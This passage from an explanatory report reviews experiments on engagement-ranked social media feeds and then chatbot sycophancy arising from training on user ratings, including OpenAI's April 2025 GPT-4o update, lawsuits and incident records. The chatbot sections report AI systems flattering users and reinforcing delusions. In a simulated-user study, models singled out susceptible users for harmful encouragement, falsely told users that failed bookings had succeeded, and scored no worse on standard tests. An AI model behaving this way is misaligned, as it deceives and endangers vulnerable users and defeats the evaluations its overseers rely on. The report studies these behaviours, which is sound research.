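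A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either. It favours accounts that post often, and users may follow some of those accounts only because the ranking algorithm recommended them. People may also have learned to write posts that the algorithm ranks highly. Milli and colleagues point out that both effects of ranking would carry over into the chronological feed, so an audit that compares the two feeds on one day could understate what ranking has done over several years.

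### What users say they want

Engagement ranking treats a click or a reply as a sign that a person wants more of the same. Milli and colleagues checked this by asking participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranker's choices to the newest tweets, but they liked its political choices less. The conflict between engagement and stated wishes therefore appeared mainly in politics, and it would be wrong to say that the ranker generally gave people what they did not want.

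The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets, putting those the person wanted to see at the top. This feed contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement-ranked one. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but about as many on the other side. Ranking posts by what people say they want might therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided. The researchers could partly avoid this by putting the less hostile tweet first when two were equally welcome.

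In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether X's ranker promoted the values its users held, instead of comparing it with their opinions of particular posts. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed.

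The study compared people's values with the values in posts using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A person's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation with the values the ranker promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

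Replies may explain the mismatch. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to disagree. If Maria replies to the post about the school closure to say the closure is unfair, the ranker counts her reply in the post's favour and gives it far more weight than a like. The ranker may then show her more posts that she objects to, which gives her more occasions to reply. Epstein and colleagues' evidence for this account was only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

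Survey answers are an imperfect measure of what people want. Someone may tell a researcher they would rather read about policy than about a politician's insult, then enjoy reading the insult. But the people in both audits had nothing obvious to gain from rejecting the ranker's choices, and wanting to sound respectable would not easily explain why they liked its political selections less but its selections overall slightly more.

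### The 2020 election experiments

A feed can contain angrier posts without making anyone's opinions more extreme. In the largest experiments on this question, academics worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to change the feeds of consenting users. Guess and colleagues gave some participants a newest-first feed for three months, in an experiment with more than 20,000 Facebook users and more than 20,000 Instagram users. Those participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

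Other experiments in the project had similar results. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, the median Facebook user got about half of their content from politically like-minded sources and 15 percent from sources on the other side. Reducing the like-minded content had no measurable effect on attitudes. Guess also led an experiment that removed reshared posts, which Facebook's researchers had linked to misinformation. Participants saw less political news, but their opinions did not detectably change.

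*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) disputed these results. It pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. For much of the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December, the newest-first feed was therefore compared with a ranked feed that limited misinformation more than usual.

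Using a different set of Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower than the newest-first feed's. As a rough illustration of how much the emergency measures might matter, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 posts in the newest-first feed were untrustworthy. The ranked feed would then have had 59. If the emergency measures had reduced the ranked feed's number by 24 percent, it would have had about 78 without them, which is 22 percent fewer than the newest-first feed instead of 41 percent fewer.

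Under those assumptions, the ranked feed still did better, but by about half as much. The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began nearly six weeks before election day, or larger, because a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the fall. The two teams also measured untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news outlets.

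The criticism applies most strongly to using the study as evidence about Facebook's feed in ordinary times. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes that Meta has cited the research as evidence that its platforms affect politics less than many people assume. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, and the Wall Street Journal had reported on the emergency plans in October 2020. But the public still does not know exactly when most of the changes took effect or what each one did. A platform can alter an experiment's result, deliberately or not, by changing its ranker while the experiment is running, and the researchers may never find out.

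The dispute weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the two groups still saw different feeds for three months and their opinions did not measurably diverge. The emergency measures make it uncertain whether this would also have been true with Facebook's normal ranker as the comparison.

### Re-ranking hostile political posts

A newest-first feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead reranked one kind of post. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The participants were 1,256 American X users who regularly saw political posts, and the experiment took place in the summer of 2024.

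A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, an extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed flagged posts down the feed, so people saw 91 percent fewer of them than a control group. In the other it added flagged posts, so people saw 23 percent more.

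Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees cooler. The first estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not noticeably affected their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

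The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts make people feel colder towards their political opponents, at least for a week. It is only indirect evidence about engagement ranking, because everyone's feed started with X's own selection. Blaming the ranker would also require evidence that it promotes such posts. Milli and colleagues found that it did in 2023. But Piccardi and colleagues found that the flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general got more than others. The ranker may therefore promote hostile posts only because they are political.

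Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Their sample consisted of 9,386 American adults, about 2,700 of whom kept the ordinary feeds. The rankers worked as follows:

- one moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning;
- another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage;
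- a third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties;
- a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value;
- a fifth added articles from 95 news sources with a range of political leanings.

Across all five rankers, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person past about 1% of others. The ranker that demoted outrage and the one that added news had the largest effects, at just over 0.04 standard deviations each.

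Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one barely statistically significant result would be weak evidence by itself. This result is more credible because the estimates for all five rankers point the same way and the effect is close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The researchers compare its size to two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation, but nobody has shown that the effect would last after people went back to their ordinary feeds.

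Users of the new feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The effect was largest for the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. People may have found the news depressing or missed the posts that the extension replaced. A feed that reduces hostility between parties can, like one ranked for engagement, conflict with what its users like.

### Switching X's ranker on and off

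X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. The experiment therefore measured the effects of turning the ranker on for chronological users and turning it off for the others.

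Turning it on made a difference. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

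The combined shift in political attitudes was 0.12 standard deviations. But party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change, and turning the ranker off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. People who turned the ranker on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who turned it off kept following the same accounts. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. If ranking has a lasting effect on whom people follow, experiments that only turn a ranker off, like those on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, will miss part of its effect.

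The result for turning the ranker on comes from about 1,200 people who had already chosen the chronological feed. They were older and better educated than the other participants. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who choose to avoid a ranker may also react to it differently.

Whether the shift counts as harm depends partly on a reader's politics, since a change in political opinion is not necessarily an injury. The more general concern is that software changed people's opinions without their asking for it. The study cannot show whether the conservative tilt was a side effect of pursuing engagement or a choice by the company. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought it, so a deliberate choice by Musk is less likely to be the whole explanation.

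### Why the political results differ

The experiments appear to contradict one another, but they changed different things.

| Experiment | Platform | Time on the changed feed | Change | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Ranked to newest-first | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Ranked to newest-first, or the reverse | None detected |
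| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 cooler towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Up to 6 months | Five new rankers | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The shortest trial here found the largest effect, although weak results are often attributed to short trials. The results seem to depend more on what the researchers changed than on how long the trial lasted. The two experiments that targeted particular kinds of content affected people's feelings about the parties, while the two that switched between ranked and chronological order did not, perhaps because switching made some of the content people saw better and some worse.

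Results also depend on what a study measures and when. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other side immediately after each tweet, when any effect should be strongest. Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes weeks or months into the experiment. Opinions about a current event, such as the Trump investigations, are also probably easier to change than a party loyalty held for 20 years. A result from Facebook during an election, with emergency measures in force, may not apply to X three years later, under a different owner and with a different ranker.

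All of these experiments are also limited because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. The Polish party that made its posts more negative after Facebook's 2018 change was writing for millions of users with ranked feeds, so a participant switched to a chronological feed would still have seen the more negative posts. If Facebook had changed the ranker for everyone, the party might have gone back to its earlier style. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that changing a whole platform would have larger effects. This is plausible, but their experiment could not measure it.

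Browser extensions also work mainly on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Participants in the experiment by Stray and colleagues could have spent more time with the old feed on their phones than with the new one on their computers. This would make the measured effects smaller than those of a change to the app itself.

### What other feeds cost the platforms

Several experiments measured whether a less hostile feed would keep people's attention just as well. If it did, a company would have little reason not to adopt it.

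Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and hid toxic content from a random group for six weeks. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own writing became less toxic. A separate survey experiment found that toxic content made people curious, but that engaging content does not necessarily leave them better off. Companies that sell advertising therefore have a conflict of interest with their users, so the problem is more than a badly chosen proxy.

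Kalra (2025) reports a much larger trade-off in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. When random posts replaced the ranked feed, users' exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 percent and their use of the platform fell by 35 percent. If exposure means the number of toxic posts seen, it may have fallen mainly because people saw fewer posts overall. Random selection also removes the useful parts of personalisation, such as showing cricket to cricket fans, so most of the drop in use may be unrelated to toxicity.

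More selective changes to ranking reduced engagement less. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the time people spent on X or in how often they liked and shared posts. With the five rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, people spent an average of 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its ranker was not holding attention as well as it could have. If so, the company had a self-interested reason to change it, as Facebook did when it found that it could stop rewarding angry reactions without losing any activity.

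### Well-being and lasting harm

Hostile posts can make people angrier while they read. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, participants who saw fewer of these posts reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale in a short survey in their feed. But by the end of the week, the researchers found no significant difference in the emotions that people associated with using social media. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being after seven weeks, and Stray and colleagues found none after several months.

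In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from a random group of their 664 participants for six weeks. Unexpectedly, the group's mental health got worse. A combined score for symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Another group, for whom the extension hid the same proportion of posts at random, showed no such change, so gaps in the feed do not explain the result.

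Loneliness may explain the harm. Users felt lonelier when toxic posts were hidden from their feeds, and the harm was greater for those who saw more posts from ordinary people than from celebrities and organisations. Hiding a relative's rude comment also hides news of that relative. Most of the hidden political posts whose leaning was clear also came from the user's own side. The effect was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users connect more through shared topics than through friendships.

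The finding needs replication because the sample was small and the much larger experiment by Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. But the interventions differed, since the 2026 study removed toxic posts while Stray and colleagues mostly reordered, replaced or added posts. Even unreplicated, the finding is a reason not to infer harm directly from an audit. A ranker can fill a feed with unpleasant posts that people dislike without those posts causing anxiety or depression.

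There is better evidence that social media as a whole can harm well-being. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compare their result with two experiments in which people left Facebook before an election. Leaving improved well-being by 0.09 SD in 2018 and a similar measure by about 0.06 SD in 2020. But people who left Facebook also stopped getting notifications and seeing their friends' photos, and they got back the time they had spent there, so these experiments cannot show how much of the benefit came from avoiding the ranking algorithm.

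The nearest evidence on young people comes from a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. It found that the arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, possibly because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Engagement ranking probably explains little of that result, because Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006.

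The American feed experiments recruited adults, while the settlement between Meta and the states concerns users under 18. Results from adults may not apply to teenagers, who may be more sensitive to what they see or may use the platforms differently. The settlement will let teenagers choose a feed that is not personalised, but those who choose it will probably differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are already worried about their own use. To learn whether the ranking itself affects teenagers, Meta or an outside researcher would have to offer the non-personalised feed to one randomly chosen group but not another, and follow both for longer than a few months.

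## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Feed rankers learn from clicks and replies, while chatbots learn partly from ratings. People tend to rate a reply higher when it agrees with them, so training on ratings can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

### How ratings reward agreement

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then on people's reactions, usually in four steps:

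1. The chatbot writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. Paid raters or ordinary users choose the reply they prefer, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgments and give each reply a score.
4. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

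Suppose Leo tells a chatbot that he stopped speaking to his sister because she forgot his birthday, and asks whether he was right. Reply A suggests that he call her. Reply B assures him that he was right. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer B. Many reward models assume that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

chance of preferring B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

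Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and a 60 percent preference for B corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. In a standard version of the fourth step, training that runs to completion changes the odds of the chatbot giving reply B instead of reply A as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((r_B − r_A) / β)

Training can make a chatbot almost always give a reply that only a modest majority of raters preferred. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the training penalises departures from the original chatbot. If the original chatbot gave the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, the odds after training are about 58 to 1 in favour of the agreeable reply. Leo now gets that reply 98 percent of the time, although 40 percent of raters preferred the other one.

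Leo's rating is a proxy for what helps him. He gives it before he knows how the quarrel will end, and nobody asks his sister for one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and two other institutions, points out that most preference data capture only short-term reactions like this. Developers now also train chatbots on material based on written principles, but human feedback is still central.

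### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case involves GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see the new version was not behaving as expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

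OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". It wrote in a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's guidelines, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

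Suppose the primary signal favours the reply that tells Leo to call his sister, but Leo is more likely to give the other reply a thumbs-up. The effect then depends on how much weight each signal gets.

| Reply | Primary score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if thumbs-up has weight 0.5 | Total if thumbs-up has weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests that he call her | 0.8 | 50% | 1.05 | 1.55 |
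| Assures him he was right | 0.5 | 80% | 0.90 | 1.70 |

The agreeable reply wins once the weight on approval exceeds 1. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the real ones.

Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

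The A/B test and the training both relied on users' immediate approval, so a model that had learned to please users would also do well in the test. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good.

The two accounts are strong evidence of what OpenAI's tests showed, because the company had little to gain from admitting that it had overlooked a warning. They are weaker evidence of the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

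### Training on simulated users

Researchers need an experiment to separate the effect of approval training from the effects of other changes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which other language models played the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the simulated users' ratings.

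The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds:

- In therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.
- When users were unsure about a harmful step, such as starting to smoke, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.
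- When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible.

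An average score can hide this pattern. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to all of the susceptible 2 percent of users and to nobody else, a test on randomly chosen users finds no problem in about 98 of 100 conversations. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on the models they trained. The scores were often no worse than before training, and in the 2 percent version the difference disappeared.

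Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

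No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They describe one of these settings as unrealistic. In it, users enjoy the harmful act and then rate the chatbot more highly. The results were similar with larger models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system. The experiment is good evidence that training on users' approval can produce targeted harm, but it cannot show how often commercial training does so.

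### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than the human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

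Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
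|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got critical ones. In the live chat, the differences were about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these effects. When asked to write to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of people who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic ones.

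Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. In the live chat, they were also 13 percent more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Training a chatbot on ratings like these would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, and some of the gap may come from critical replies making people more contrite. In the live chat, the researchers had only one side of each story, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study measured intentions soon after one conversation, so it does not show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

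### How users rated real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the text so that nobody had to read it. They searched for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

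About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to leave users with false beliefs. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and Claude rarely invented falsehoods outright. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Users usually asked for this validation and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew during the conversation.

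About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. A chatbot's average rate across all uses could therefore be low mainly because so many people use it to write code.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. When there were signs of actual harm, ratings were below average if users had sent a message written by Claude and regretted it, but above average if they had come to believe something false. Users with a new false belief usually don't know that anything has gone wrong, unlike those who regret a message.

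A further test suggests that developers can limit the damage. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random, so the reward model did not correct the problem, but it did not amplify it either, as raw thumbs-up ratings might. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that a broader reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the company gave users' ratings more influence.

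The study used Claude models to grade conversations with Claude. The models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a model could rate a moderate case as severe and still count as agreeing. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the researchers could not tell how the same person would have rated a less agreeable reply.

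Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or people had become more willing to confide in them. Most conversations in the December sample involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may behave better or worse.

### Incident entries and lawsuits

The gravest allegations come from incident records and lawsuits. Three entries in the AI Incident Database, all in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, concern people who used ChatGPT:

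- Incident 1491 links ChatGPT to a delusional state before a homicide and an assault in Readfield, Maine. Its date is 19 February 2025.
- Incident 1569 alleges that GPT-4o reinforced the delusions of Michael Lines, a Californian, before a suicide attempt. Its date is 28 March 2025.
- Incident 1535 alleges that OpenAI failed to intervene in conversations before the suicide of Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal. Its date is 2 July 2025.

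Of these allegations, only the one in the entry on Lines directly describes sycophancy. The Carrier entry is about a missing safeguard, and the Maine entry reports that people cited the use of ChatGPT without specifying what the chatbot did.

None of the three dates falls in the few days when the withdrawn version of GPT-4o was in use. If flattery contributed to the events of February and March, it came from an earlier version. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* likewise argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing delusions for some time and that the April update made the problem much worse.

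Two of the entries appear to match lawsuits. In June 2026 a mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The following month a man with bipolar disorder sued over GPT-4o, as Carroll (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*.

The best-known case is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update. In August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the case. In its answer in November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts before he used the chatbot, and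 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered Raine's case to be coordinated with others against OpenAI in California. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that the judge had paused them until a trial judge was appointed. Coordination lets one court handle the questions the cases share, but it does not determine whether the allegations are true.

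Of the eight cases in the motion for coordination, five alleged wrongful death and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other six concerned adults, so parental controls like those in Meta's settlement with the states would not have applied to them.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and that their lawyers expected these to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, and Florida had done so in June. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase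 engagement and make them dependent on its products.

Some alleged victims never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked for several weeks after his former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was a temporary precaution and did not determine what caused his behaviour.

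In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Causation in a single case

These cases are better documented than most entries in the incident databases because chat logs can record exactly what a person wrote, what the chatbot replied and whether it suggested getting help. Readers still can't tell from the logs what the person would have done without those replies.

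Causation is harder to establish when the user was already ill. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, the man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. By his own account he was already ill, so the dispute is over how much worse the chatbot made him. His illness is another possible explanation for the suicide attempt, but it does not clear the company, since a product can injure someone precisely because that person is vulnerable.

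Distress can also lead people to use a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. Because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, some people would harm themselves soon after talking to one even if its replies had no effect.

The answer also depends on what ChatGPT is compared with. Someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody might have been better off with ChatGPT than without it, but still worse off than with a chatbot that challenged the delusion. A claim of defective design concerns the comparison with the safer chatbot. Experts can use the log to identify replies that a safer design would have changed, but they still have to estimate how the person would have responded.

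Cheng and colleagues showed in experiments that sycophantic replies can change people's judgment on average, but they studied everyday conflicts to keep the risk to participants low. No ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that agrees with them, so experiments cannot test the effect on them directly. The existing experiments make the plaintiffs' account of how chatbots contributed to the deaths more believable, but they don't establish that this happened in any particular case.

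### Malfunction or objective

OpenAI has good reason to call the GPT-4o update a failure. Its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy, it did not intend the effects, and it withdrew the update within days. CSET's early coding scheme would class this as a failure of specification, because the system's behaviour did not match what its designers really wanted.

Judged by its stated objective, however, the training worked. OpenAI rewarded replies that users liked, the model produced more of them, and users in the A/B test liked the result. Likewise, in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models earned the highest reward by picking out susceptible users. A more powerful training method would probably have made these systems more sycophantic.

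Some chatbot harms look more like malfunctions. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If a chatbot refers a user to a helpline at first but stops after hundreds of messages, a safeguard has failed. A single case can involve both a failed safeguard and the effects of training on users' approval.

Cheng and colleagues see a conflict of interest as well as a bad proxy, because sycophancy attracts users and so developers have little incentive to reduce it. The states make a similar argument in court. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is some evidence against this view, but it shows only that the company would not tolerate extreme and very visible sycophancy. The chatbot that people preferred in the live-chat experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, and flattery at that level is less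 likely to provoke complaints.

OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help Leo, who may regret the advice once he misses his sister. It would do less for someone who believes in a conspiracy and remains grateful to the chatbot for revealing it. It would not help a woman whose former partner has delusions about her, because her satisfaction is not part of the score.

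## Which harms reach the public records

A lawsuit over a chatbot reaches the incident databases fairly easily, because it names a product, a victim and a date. For many harms from working systems, nobody has identified these details. Someone denied a loan because of a program's score, for example, may never learn that a program was involved. The databases therefore have a reporting bias, a systematic difference between the harms that occur and the harms on record.

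### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. A harm gets through only if it passes all of them:

1. Detection: someone can notice the harm.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: a database picks up the report.
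6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Suppose an American shop's chatbot insults a customer. She sees the insult at once, knows that a chatbot wrote it and posts a screenshot. The post goes viral, newspapers cover it, the shop apologises, and a reader submits one of the articles to an incident database. The insult has a date and an obvious victim, so the editors accept the submission.

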